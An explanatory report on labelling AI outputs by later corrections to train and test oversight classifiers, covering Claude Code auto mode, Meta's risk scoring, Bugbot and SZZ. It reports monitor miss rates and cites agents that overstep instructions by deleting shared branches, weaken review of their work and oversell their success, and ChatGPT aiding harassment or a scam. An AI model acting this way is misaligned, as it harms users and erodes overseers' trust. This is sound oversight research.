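# Using later corrections as ground truth for training AI oversight classifiers

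## What it means to label AI outputs by their later corrections

An oversight classifier is a model that predicts whether an AI system's output or action is harmful, so that someone can block, flag or review it. Developers need labelled examples to train and test the classifier. An easy way to label them is to look at what people did afterwards. An output is labelled "harmful" if someone later fixed, reverted, edited or reported it, and "safe" otherwise. Software engineers have labelled faulty code this way since 2005, and they have measured how often the labels are wrong.

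### What the classifier does and how developers score it

Coding agents, programs in which a language model edits files and runs commands on its own, are a current example. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked its user for permission before running a command. In its "auto mode", a classifier makes that decision instead. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder go through without a check. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands and web requests. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. A fast first pass leans toward blocking, and a slower pass reasons through whatever the first one flagged. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*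 (2026), new sessions on three Anthropic subscription plans have started in this mode since August 14, 2026.

Other oversight classifiers work after the event. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model Claude assesses each conversation right after responding and gives it a priority score for human review. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of monitoring that include a model-based reviewer and a human response.

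A false positive is a harmless output that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful output that it lets through. On real cases, Anthropic found that its full pipeline blocked 0.4% of benign actions and let through 17% of dangerous ones. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a classifier flags, so the pipeline's recall was 83%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, and it depends heavily on how rare harm is.

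In *SZZ Unleashed*, Borg, Svensson and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to predict which commits (recorded code changes) to Jenkins, an open-source automation server, would introduce a bug. The labels were inferred from later bug fixes, and only 3.6% of the commits were labeled bug-introducing. One version of the classifier flagged nearly every commit. It caught 94.5% of the commits labeled bug-introducing (its recall), but only 3.7% of its flags matched the labels (its precision), about what random picking would give. Another version flagged very few commits and had a precision of 15.6% and a recall of 2.6%.

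### Why good labels are scarce

Real examples of harm are rare. Anthropic had 10,000 ordinary actions by its coding agent to test on but only 52 real dangerous ones, because the agent had to attempt each one in a real session and someone had to capture and label it. A 17% miss rate on those 52 is about nine misses, with a standard 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The trade publication IT Brief UK reports that tens of millions of internal coding sessions at OpenAI over five months produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from the company's own deliberate tests, and that no real conversation reached the highest level.

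Rates also vary a good deal with the population of sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce, used a language model to grade sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding-agent sessions (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026). Agents severely weakened review of their work without permission in 1.9% of those sessions, and severely oversold their success in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%.

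Experts could read and label outputs one by one, but this takes a lot of time. In *Data Preparation for Software Vulnerability Prediction*, Croft, Xie and Babar (2021) reviewed 61 studies that train models to find security flaws in code. They report that Zhou and colleagues spent 600 working hours curating a dataset by hand, and cite an estimate that a security reviewer covers about 500 lines of code an hour. At that pace, one person would need 2,000 hours, or about a working year, to review a program of a million lines.

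Developers can also invent harmful examples, which come already labelled, but these tend to be simpler than real ones. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, warn that synthetic data may lack the complexity and noise of real data, and they treat even its initial labels as weak. *UniGuard* (2026) includes a similar caveat about the agent traces generated to train its safety classifier. In the vulnerability literature, Croft and colleagues cite a finding that synthetic code can significantly inflate a model's reported performance. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, compared with 17% of the real dangerous actions. That gap fits the pattern, but the two sets contain different harms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using invented examples.

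Another shortcut is to use a stronger model's judgments as the ground truth. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5's self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags. Such a comparison misses any harm that both models overlook. Later corrections are attractive because they come from people during real use, at almost no extra cost.

### The labelling rule and its two halves

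The rule combines two claims, that corrected outputs are harmful and that uncorrected outputs are safe. Let H mean that an output is harmful and C that someone later corrected it. The first claim is always true when P(H | C) = 1, meaning that people correct only harmful outputs. The second is always true when P(C | H) = 1, meaning that people correct every harmful output. Neither claim implies the other, because a team might correct only harmful outputs but miss most of them, or correct every harmful output but also rewrite hundreds of good ones.

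"Uncorrected means safe" is a much stronger assumption than "corrected means unsafe." When someone corrects an output, a reviewer who doubts the label can reread the case. When nobody corrects it, the only evidence is the lack of a correction. Safe outputs go uncorrected, but so do unsafe ones when nobody checks them, when someone checks and misses the fault, or when someone sees the fault and discards the output without reporting it. Uncorrected outputs far outnumber corrected ones, and few of them are harmful, so a team would have to inspect a large sample to test the assumption, which is the kind of manual review the method was supposed to avoid.

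Croft and colleagues similarly point out that vulnerability reports label only vulnerable code. The remaining code has no source of labels, so they suggest calling it "unlabeled" rather than "non-vulnerable". IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as additional incidents. If OpenAI had treated the absence of an employee report as proof of safety, it would have labeled those additional incidents "safe".

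A study can label corrected outputs as failures without labeling uncorrected outputs as successes. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 coding-agent sessions for misalignment, which they counted only where a developer visibly pushed back. They excluded silent rejections and direct edits, so they don't claim that the remaining interactions went well. But a classifier also needs negative examples, and it is tempting to take them from those remaining interactions, which may include failures that developers silently rejected or fixed themselves.

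### Why the evidence comes from software

Software projects keep an unusually full history. A version archive records who changed which lines and when, and a separate database records the problems people reported. When developers commit a bug fix, they often include the bug report's number in the commit message. In *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005) combined these records in an algorithm, now called SZZ after their initials, that traces a fix back to the commit that introduced the bug. Borg and colleagues cite a literature review that found 187 studies using it.

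Security researchers have done similar work on vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker can exploit. Each disclosed vulnerability gets an entry, called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), in a public catalogue, and researchers can use the entry's identifier to look for the commit that repaired the fault. Vulnerabilities are probably a better guide to harmful AI outputs than ordinary bugs are, because they are rarer and harder to notice. Shin and Williams, cited by Croft and colleagues, found seven times as many reported faults as reported vulnerabilities, and a program with a vulnerability may still do everything its users ask of it.

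The method of labeling work by its later corrections carries over easily from software to coding agents. The logs that Baumann and colleagues collected connect each session to the resulting commits and mark which lines the agent wrote. The comparison with software needs more care for other AI outputs. No later commit repairs a chatbot's bad advice, and most people who receive it have no reason to go back and report it.

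### Five steps behind every label

An output receives a correction label only after someone notices a fault in it, someone corrects it, and a person or program links the correction to the output.

The first source of error is a skewed record of AI outputs. If a filter blocks an action before it runs, nobody sees what the action would have done. SWE-chat contains only sessions from open-source developers who chose to log them, and Baumann and colleagues caution that these early adopters may differ from other users. Studies of vulnerable code have a similar gap because companies rarely share private code with researchers.

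People may fail to correct a harmful output because they don't notice the harm. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers guarding their own code might do better. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval. Still, a drop that large within a session suggests that a person who raises no objection may not have checked.

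People may notice a fault without leaving a usable record of it, and they also correct things that harmed nobody. In SWE-chat, users deleted about 30% of the code that agents produced before it reached a commit, and a deletion doesn't record the reason for it. Users also pushed back in about half of all turns, through corrections, complaints of failure and interruptions, which is far more often than any plausible rate of serious harm. In the sessions Tang and colleagues studied, 90.5% of the episodes required extra effort from the developer or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage. The exact share is uncertain because the model that graded the damage matched expert judgement only 64% of the time.

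Linking bug reports to code changes misses some links and creates false ones. Śliwerski and colleagues could connect only 47% of the fixed bugs in Eclipse, a programming environment, to any change in its code, and 55% of those in the Mozilla project. One Eclipse developer typed bug number 53784, but the description plainly matched bug 53284. A crude search could also wrongly link a commit message about updating copyrights to 2004 with bug 2004.

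Finally, a team can label the wrong unit or label it too early. If one command out of a hundred in a session was harmful, labelling the whole session "harmful" mislabels the other ninety-nine. If the team builds its dataset a month before someone repairs a fault, it will label that fault "safe".

Each step works only on what the previous one passed along, so the losses multiply. Suppose people notice half of the harmful outputs and correct half of those they notice. The correction probability, meaning the chance that a given harmful output gets corrected, is then one in four. If a linking program can trace only half of those corrections, one in eight harmful outputs gets the label "harmful".

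### A running example

Suppose a coding agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 200 are harmful. People later correct 50 of the harmful actions. They also correct 50 harmless ones, perhaps because they disliked the style or changed their minds. Assume every correction is linked to the right action.

| | Later corrected: label "harmful" | Never corrected: label "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 50 | 150 | 200 |
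| Truly harmless | 50 | 9,750 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The numbers are invented but plausible. The 2% harm rate is close to what Zhang at Transluce measured for each of two severe behaviours in SWE-chat, though that measurement was per session rather than per action. The 25% correction probability is higher than the 13.6% refusal rate among Anthropic's testers.

Half of the 100 positive labels are wrong, and the labels miss 150 of the 200 harmful actions. The people in the example still discriminate quite well. They correct 25% of the harmful actions and only about 0.5% of the harmless ones, a ratio of 49 to 1. Half of the positives are wrong because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by the same ratio.

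The labels are correct for 9,800 of the 10,000 actions, but marking every action "safe" would be just as accurate. Only 1.5% of the actions labeled "safe" are harmful, but they make up most of the harmful actions. The "harmful" labels become less reliable when harm is rarer. If only 20 of the 10,000 actions were harmful and people's correction habits stayed the same, they would correct about 5 harmful actions and 51 harmless ones, so roughly nine in ten "harmful" labels would be wrong.

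## Where AI developers use later corrections today

Published examples of oversight classifiers trained directly on later corrections are rare. The best documented come from Meta and Amazon, which train models on code changes that later caused incidents. Other developers use corrections in more limited ways. Anthropic tests a classifier on them, and OpenAI uses signs of user dissatisfaction to choose which conversations to examine. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tunes its automatic code reviewer based on whether programmers fix the problems it reports. Companies may do more of this than they publish.

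### Training data: code changes that caused incidents

Meta's Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a code change is to cause a serious incident, such as an outage or a privacy fault. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained it on 855,282 changes from one organisation within Meta, of which 1,981 (0.23%) had caused an incident.

After each incident, Meta's experts review what happened and identify the trigger. If the trigger was a code change, that change becomes a positive example. Abreu and colleagues point out that nearly all earlier research used a noisier method, inferring the faulty change from the later fix. The negative examples are just the changes that no review identified as a trigger, so a change that caused a smaller fault counts as safe if someone fixed it without declaring an incident.

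The best version started from CodeLlama, an open language model for code. Meta trained it further on the company's history of code changes. The developers then trained it to read each change's title, test plan and altered lines and produce a 1 if the change had caused an incident or a 0 if it had not. A model could be right 99.8% of the time by always answering 0, so they resampled the training data to contain five safe changes for every harmful one. In use, the risk score is the probability that the model assigns to 1.

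The model's test set contained 181,052 later changes, 305 of which caused incidents. At sensitive times, such as weekends and the holiday shopping season, Meta blocks the riskiest 5%, 10% or 50% of changes. The table gives the percentage of incidents each setting would have caught.

| Model | Riskiest 5% blocked | Riskiest 10% blocked | Riskiest 50% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
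| Logistic regression on hand-picked features | 18.7 | 27.9 | 84.6 |
| Language model left unchanged, with a small classifier on top | 12.1 | 22.6 | 75.7 |
| Same language model, fine-tuned on the incident labels | 26.2 | 42.3 | 88.5 |

At the 10% setting, the fine-tuned model would have blocked about 18,100 changes to catch about 129 incidents, or roughly one incident for every 140 blocked changes. That is four times better than chance, but a flag is weak evidence that a particular change is harmful. Meta uses flags to delay changes, and the programmer can revise the change, wait until the sensitive period ends or ask for an exception. The model also worked in a second organisation at Meta, whose changes were not in its training data. At the 10% setting, it caught 39.4% of incidents there, compared with 26.3% for that organisation's existing regression model.

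A newer version runs on Llama 3 70B, a larger language model. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) tried to show programmers which part of a flagged change was risky. The model could not learn this from the incident labels, which apply to whole changes, so experts marked the lines that caused a set of past outages. When the tool highlighted two blocks of code per change, it included one of these lines 54% of the time, and programmers had to read about a quarter of the changed lines. Early users gave the highlighting 48 negative ratings and seven positive ones. Only 17 of the negative ratings came with a written comment, and the complaints included highlighting of boilerplate and test files.

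Meta now also uses the Diff Risk Score to help supervise AI. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of code changes per developer rose 51% in a year, with AI agents responsible for more than 80% of the growth. Reviewers fell behind, so Meta built RADAR, a system that accepts some changes without human review. To be accepted, most AI-written changes must pass a set of fixed rules, a Diff Risk Score check and a review by a language model. Changes from some trusted sources of AI-written code need only score among the safest 50%, while others must score among the safest 20%. Trust depends partly on later corrections. Before Meta lets RADAR accept changes that its coding agent makes using a particular preset instruction, changes made with that instruction must have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days, and people must have reverted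 or rejected few of them.

RADAR had accepted more than 331,000 changes by the time of the study. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and led to incidents a fiftieth as often. However, RADAR selects changes that already look safe, so the comparison doesn't show how human reviewers would have done on the same changes. Adams and colleagues also caution that people may fix a fault without declaring an incident, and may revert a change as a precaution. As an example of the score's performance, they say it catches 60% of incidents while flagging 10% of changes. Liu and colleagues put the figure at over 40%, so it is unclear how much the model has improved since 2024.

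Amazon Prime Video wanted to avoid freezing all code changes during live sports. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) began with 377 reports of incidents attributed to a code change. A language model extracted the commits named in the reports, and experts checked the links. The final dataset had 149 harmful commits and 2,831 others, which matched the company's finding that about 5% of its production commits lead to incidents.

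Their best classifier caught 79% of the harmful commits, and 93% of its flags were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was prompted with six labelled examples and not trained on the rest, caught 78%, but only 16% of its flags were correct. Training on the company's own incidents therefore mainly reduced false alarms. The size of the gap is uncertain because the dataset is small and the developers used ten-fold cross-validation, which can train a model on later commits and test it on earlier ones. Meta's split by date is a stricter test. Incidents were also about 25 times as common in Amazon's data as in Meta's, which makes high precision much easier to reach.

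Outside these companies, Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mockus trained an open-source counterpart on a public dataset of commits to Apache projects (*DRS-OSS*, 2025). In their simulation, blocking the 10% of commits that the model rated riskiest would stop 50.3% of those labelled defect-inducing, and blocking 30% would stop 86.4%. The labels cover ordinary defects, which are far more common than Meta's incidents, so these figures don't show that the open model is better than Meta's.

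### Test cases: actions that someone denied or flagged

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is a general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, following a written prompt with more than twenty default rules about what to block. Anthropic describes using corrections to test the classifier, not to train it. The tests included 52 real dangerous actions from sessions in which an employee denied the action or it was flagged later.

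All 52 are what Anthropic calls "overeager" actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would allow. In one example from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it deleted branches from the shared server. In another, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else.

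The classifier's fast first stage missed 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of the 10,000 ordinary ones. Adding the slower second stage cut the blocked ordinary actions from about 850 to about 40, but it let through about five more dangerous actions, raising the miss rate to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission for the agent to overwrite the project's history.

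These results probably overstate the classifier's performance somewhat. Anthropic tuned the first stage on the same 52 actions and used its overeagerness test set to decide what information to give the classifier. The classifier might miss a larger share of a fresh set, and 52 cases leave a wide margin of error. The set also contains only dangers that someone noticed, and most of Anthropic's paid testers missed the one placed in front of them. Anthropic doesn't mention anyone checking the 10,000 ordinary actions by hand. If nobody did, a dangerous action that both the employee and the classifier allowed would count as a correct decision.

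OpenAI and Cursor have similar classifiers but test them more on synthetic cases. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that OpenAI's classifier denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. To measure convenience, they compared the classifier's decisions with those of users who had approved an agent's requests. The classifier approved 99.1% of requests on real internal traffic. This shows that it rarely obstructs work, but not that the actions it approved were safe. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that users sometimes approve commands without fully understanding them.

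In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak of Cursor describe a test set of 6,122 labelled rows drawn from about 12 hours of internal sessions. They added synthetic cases because the worst actions rarely appear in normal use. They don't say who labelled the rows or whether any labels came from later corrections.

### Search signal: users whose mood gets worse

Many people who receive a bad answer never correct it, but their next messages may show frustration. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used this reaction to search for problems that OpenAI had not thought to test for. Reasoning models read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it and looked for users whose mood got worse. The models then considered whether something ChatGPT did wrong might explain the change, and grouped the problems they found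 by theme.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. That difference can help find violations, but it is far too small to justify labelling every such conversation "harmful". If 2% of all conversations contained a violation, about 4% of the worsening ones would, so the label would be wrong about 96% of the time. Sheahan therefore uses mood to choose conversations for closer inspection, not as a target for optimisation. The twofold figure also depends on how the conversations were inspected. If the models that looked for violations could see the user's annoyance, they may have been more likely to report violations in those conversations.

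Sometimes a user's distress helped reveal a harm that had not caused it. In one conversation, ChatGPT gave a user increasingly forceful advice on how to make a girl cry. The user became anxious because she had not replied, but the violation concerned the treatment of the girl. In another, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The models flagged this conversation because the pleas for money sounded distressed, so they might have missed a calmer scammer. Sheahan calls the catch fortunate.

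Sheahan also compared the AI judges with human experts, using a mixture of real conversations and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The judges rated each problem's severity from 0 to 7. GPT-5 agreed with the experts more closely than the older o3 and o1 models, and was better at finding real problems without raising false alarms. This supports using capable models for the second step of the search. The comparison doesn't measure how many harmful conversations the first step misses because the user stayed content.

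### Tuning target: reported bugs that programmers fixed

Cursor's Bugbot reads pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes, and comments on possible bugs. When a programmer merges the pull request into the main code, a language model checks whether the final version fixes each reported bug. The share fixed is called the resolution rate. Zhao reports in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that this rate rose from 52% in July 2025 to nearly 80%. Cursor's developers tested changes to Bugbot and released the ones that raised the rate. According to *Building a better Bugbot*, they had run about 40 major experiments by the time the rate reached 70%.

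An unresolved report isn't necessarily a false positive, although Zhao writes that the 52% figure indicated "the rest were false positives." A programmer may agree that a bug is real but leave it for another day, or may fix a trivial point because doing so is easier than arguing. A team that tunes for the resolution rate could end up with a tool that reports only easy fixes. The number of resolved bugs per pull request more than doubled during Cursor's experiments, which is some evidence against this. But neither figure measures how many serious bugs Bugbot missed, or how many real ones programmers ignored.

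The check can also be wrong. In the Cursor forum thread *Bugbot appears to resolve prior inline findings after an unrelated commit*, KemalY complained that Bugbot had closed a finding although nobody had touched the relevant code. A Cursor employee replied that the model that compares versions between commits can wrongly mark an issue as fixed, and that there was no easy remedy. In another thread, *Bugbot 'issues resolved'*, Cursor explained that the separate check at merge time can miss a real fix, though not often. Cursor's forum replies don't give an error rate for either check.

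Bugbot now also adapts to each codebase through "learned rules", which are extra instructions for future reviews. It draws them from votes on its comments, programmers' replies, and human reviewers' comments about problems it missed. The human reviewers' comments are especially useful because votes and replies concern only the bugs Bugbot reported. A candidate rule takes effect once enough evidence supports it, and Bugbot can switch it off if reactions turn negative. More than 110,000 code repositories have enabled the feature, producing more than 44,000 rules.

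*How to Make LLMs Shut Up*, from the competitor Greptile, describes a filter built from programmers' reactions. The tool stored numerical representations of past comments that each team had acted on, upvoted or downvoted, and used them to filter new comments for that team. This comes close to a classifier trained on later corrections, but it predicts whether a team wants a comment, not whether the code is harmful. Greptile's documentation says that the tool always shows critical issues, whatever the team's past reactions.

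OpenAI tracks a similar rate but interprets it more cautiously. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that programmers changed the code after 53% of the AI reviewer's comments on human-written pull requests, and after 46% of its comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Because the same model writes and reviews the Codex code, OpenAI monitors these figures for signs that it reviews its own work less strictly. OpenAI judges the reviewer similarly effective on both so far, but acknowledges that the two sets of pull requests differ. People may also be less inclined to act on comments about code they did not write.

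The same researchers tested the reviewer on bugs that people had already confirmed. They note that this test can't show whether any new problems the reviewer finds are real, so someone has to check those separately.

### The case for correction labels

Developers value corrections mainly because they show how AI systems fail in real work. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate on its 52 real cases "the honest number". Invented tests can include only failures that a person or model came up with, and some failures become visible only afterwards. One ChatGPT user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, without making clear whether it should remove cells or entire rows. ChatGPT chose rows and offered no backup. The code worked as written, and Sheahan notes that the mistake would have been hard to detect if the user had not run the macro, lost the data and complained.

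Corrections from real use are a good guide to the failures that users often meet, but a poor source of tests for rare disasters. OpenAI's Auto-review developers turned to synthetic cases because their internal traffic contained too few dangerous actions.

Corrections can also reflect knowledge that an outside labeller lacks. Anthropic's classifier failed mostly on questions of consent, and the person who gave the instruction is the best judge of what it permitted. A hired annotator reading "clean up the PR" would have to guess, much as the classifier did. Incident reviews have a similar advantage, because engineers investigating an outage have logs and knowledge of the system that nobody had when the change was submitted.

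Much of the work needed to produce these labels already happens for other reasons. Meta and Amazon investigate incidents whether or not they train a classifier, and users deny commands to protect their own work. Turning the records into labels still takes effort. Amazon's reports had inconsistent formats, and its experts had to confirm which commit caused each incident. But they did not have to read thousands of ordinary commits to find a few harmful ones, which accounts for most of the expense of manual labelling.

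New corrections keep arriving as models, users and tasks change, but there are far fewer for serious harms that experts have checked. Bugbot reviews hundreds of thousands of pull requests a day, and a language model decides whether programmers fixed the problems Bugbot reported. The Meta organisation that supplied the Diff Risk Score's training data had about four expert-reviewed incidents a day. Anthropic had 52 dangerous actions in total when it published its results, and said it would keep adding more.

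## Tracing a correction back to the output that caused the problem

A correction shows that something went wrong, but the label "harmful" belongs on the earlier output that caused the problem. In software, researchers usually use the SZZ algorithm to find the commit that introduced a bug. When they checked its results against programmers' own statements about which commits caused bugs, roughly half of the commits it identified were wrong, and it missed roughly half of the right ones. AI agents that search a project's history now do much better, though they still make mistakes.

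### How SZZ works

Consider an invented program that deletes old backups to save space. In mid-March it contains this function:

```
def delete_old(backups):
    for b in backups:
        if b.age_days > 3:
            b.delete()
```

Three commits make up the function's history.

| Commit | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 January | Adds the function, which deletes backups older than 30 days |
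| B | 2 March | Changes 30 to 3 by mistake |
| C | 20 March | Changes 3 back to 30 |

On 18 March, a user reports that week-old backups have disappeared, and the team files this as bug 412.

SZZ first looks for the fix by searching commit messages for numbers that match bug reports, and finds "Fix #412" on commit C. A matching number could be a coincidence, so SZZ also checks whether someone marked the bug as fixed, whether the team assigned it to the person who made the commit, whether the commit message repeats the bug's title or description, and whether the report has one of the changed files attached (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, *Issues with SZZ*, 2019). A commit that passes at least two of these four checks counts as a fix. A commit that passes only one also needs a word such as "bug" or "fix" in its message, or an unmistakable bug number.

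SZZ then lists the lines that the fix removed or changed. Commit C changed only the line containing the 3. The command "git blame" shows which commit last altered a given line, and here it returns commit B.

The last step is to filter the candidates by date. Commit B came before the bug report, so it could have caused the bug. A commit from 19 March would be too late to have caused it, so SZZ would drop that commit unless it was a partial fix or introduced another bug. SZZ correctly labels B as bug-introducing.

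Suppose that on 10 March a programmer had replaced the tabs in the file with spaces. The program would behave as before, but every indented line would have a new "last altered" date, so "git blame" would return the reformatting commit instead of B. The harmless reformatting commit would then be wrongly labelled "harmful", and B would wrongly stay "safe".

A different bug defeats the method altogether. Suppose a user has only one backup, it is 40 days old, and the program deletes it. The fix adds two lines at the top of the function:

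```
    if len(backups) == 1:
        return
```

The fix removes no lines, so "git blame" has nothing to look up, and Commit A, which left out the check, keeps its "safe" label. Researchers use the term "ghost commit" for a commit that SZZ cannot trace for reasons like this.

### Half of the supposed fixes are not fixes

Herbold and colleagues tested the step of SZZ that finds bug fixes, using 398 releases of 38 Apache Software Foundation projects. They combined manual checks with improved automatic rules to establish which commits fixed bugs. Only about half of the commits SZZ identified as bug fixes were correct, and SZZ missed about a fifth of the real fixes.

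Part of the trouble was that about a quarter of the links between commits and bugs were wrong or missing. Misfiled bug reports were a larger problem. For every 100 reports correctly filed as bugs, another 74 filed as bugs described something else, such as a request for an improvement. SZZ treats the resulting commits as fixes, and "git blame" then identifies an earlier commit as the source of a bug that never existed. Even a real fix may be a tangled change, which includes unrelated edits, and SZZ traces those lines too.

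A team that searches an AI agent's logs for corrections faces the same difficulty. Meta and Amazon largely avoid it by starting from incident investigations.

### How often the trace is right

Testing the tracing step requires knowing which commit introduced each bug. Śliwerski and colleagues did not test the step in their original study. Most researchers who later proposed improvements checked their own results by hand, on between 25 and 365 bug fixes in code they had not written.

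Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, found a better source of answers in commit messages. Programmers sometimes name the earlier commit that introduced the bug they are fixing, as in "fix bug in comparator introduced by e58f75d". Rosa and colleagues searched 19.6 million commits for such messages. Automatic language rules picked out 3,585, and a manual check left 1,930. The people who fixed these bugs knew the code, so their statements are more trustworthy than an outsider's judgement. But the set contains only bugs whose origin somebody knew and recorded, and few come from any one project.

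The Linux kernel offers a much larger set. Since October 2013, its programmers have added a "Fixes:" line to each repair, naming the commit that introduced the bug, and reviewers check this line along with the code. In *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023) collected 76,046 pairs of repairs and bug-introducing commits and ran six versions of SZZ on them. Every version had precision (the share of commits SZZ identified that had introduced the bug) and recall (the share of bug-introducing commits that SZZ identified) between 0.40 and 0.60.

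These figures don't include errors in finding the fixes, because the "Fixes:" line already identifies the fixes. If half of the supposed fixes are real, as in the Apache projects, and half of the commits traced from those real fixes are the right ones, only about a quarter of the commits labelled "harmful" introduced the bug they are blamed for. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different projects.

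Ghost commits account for a good part of the missed cases. In the kernel, 17.47% of the fixes were ghost commits, mostly because they only added lines. Another obstacle is that more than 13% of introducing commits shared no file with the fix. In one case, a programmer changed a constant that several files used, so each of those files needed a unit conversion. The programmer overlooked one file, and the later fix added the conversion there. That file's history doesn't include the change that broke it.

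Looking further back helps only a little. Lyu, Kang and colleagues took 17,552 missed cases that did not involve ghost commits and traced each altered line through its whole history, not just to its latest change. This found the right commit in 17.7% of these cases but also produced many more false candidates. In 38% of the remaining cases, the right commit was not in the history of any file that the fix had changed.

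These omissions probably bias a classifier as well as shrinking its training set. SZZ works best when someone replaces a bad line, and worst when the fault is something missing, such as a safety check or an update to a second file. It would therefore label many faulty lines "harmful" but many omissions "safe". Since a missing permission check can be a serious security flaw, this bias could matter more than the overall error rate suggests.

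### Two decades of variants

Most later versions of SZZ add rules for ignoring harmless changes or for choosing among several candidates. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) compared the main ones on 200 fixes from the Linux data. The results below include F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is low if either is low.

| Method | What it adds to SZZ | Precision | Recall | F1 |
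|---|---|---|---|---|
| SZZ | Nothing (the original method) | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| AG-SZZ | Ignores comments, blank lines and formatting | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| MA-SZZ | Also ignores merges and other changes that leave the code as it was | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| RA-SZZ | Also ignores refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| L-SZZ | Keeps only the largest candidate | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
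| R-SZZ | Keeps only the most recent candidate | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| V-SZZ | Traces lines to their earliest version, for security flaws | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LLM4SZZ | Has a language model pick out the faulty statements and judge the candidates | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent | Replaces line tracing with an AI agent's search | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

None of the rule-based variants beat the original on this sample. RA-SZZ's main advantage went untested because its refactoring detector works only on Java and the kernel is written in C. Still, the rules can only remove candidates or follow the same lines further back, so they cannot find a commit that changed a different part of the program.

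The table also makes methods that return many candidates look better than they are. Risse and Böhme calculated precision for each fix and then averaged, so a fix that produces ten wrong commits counts no more than a fix that produces one. In a training set, all ten would become wrong labels. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) instead counted every commit, using 79 Java fixes from Rosa and colleagues' data. The original SZZ returned 186 commits, of which 52 (28%) were right. R-SZZ, which keeps only the most recent candidate, returned 69, of which 37 (54%) were right. R-SZZ therefore gave much cleaner positive labels, but it found only 47% of the true introducing commits, compared with 66% for the original.

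### AI agents as tracers

Simple-SZZ-Agent gives a coding agent the fix, its commit message and the past changes to every file the fix touched, sometimes more than a thousand changes. The agent picks a short piece of text that seems connected with the bug, searches the changes for it and reads the matches. One kernel fix replaced a call to a function named "fsleep", so the agent searched for "fsleep" and found the commit that had added the call. Another fix only added a check for an empty value. The original SZZ could not trace this fix, but the agent searched for a function named in the commit message and found the commit that created that function.

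Risse and Böhme removed the answers from the commit messages and blocked internet access. They also tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 fixes made after its training data ended, so it could not have memorised the answers, and it scored 0.82. The best combination of model and agent software scored 0.86 and cost 38 cents per fix, while the cheapest scored 0.79 for four cents. A stronger model alone was not enough, since LLM4SZZ, which follows a fixed procedure, improved only from 0.64 to 0.65 when Risse and Böhme ran it with Claude Opus 4.5.

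Thirteen of the 100 answers were wrong. In four of these cases, the true commit had changed only files that the fix did not change, so it was not among the candidates. The agent misjudged the history in three cases and picked a commit very close to the right one in two. The programmers' answer looked doubtful in three others, and the last case was too complicated to settle.

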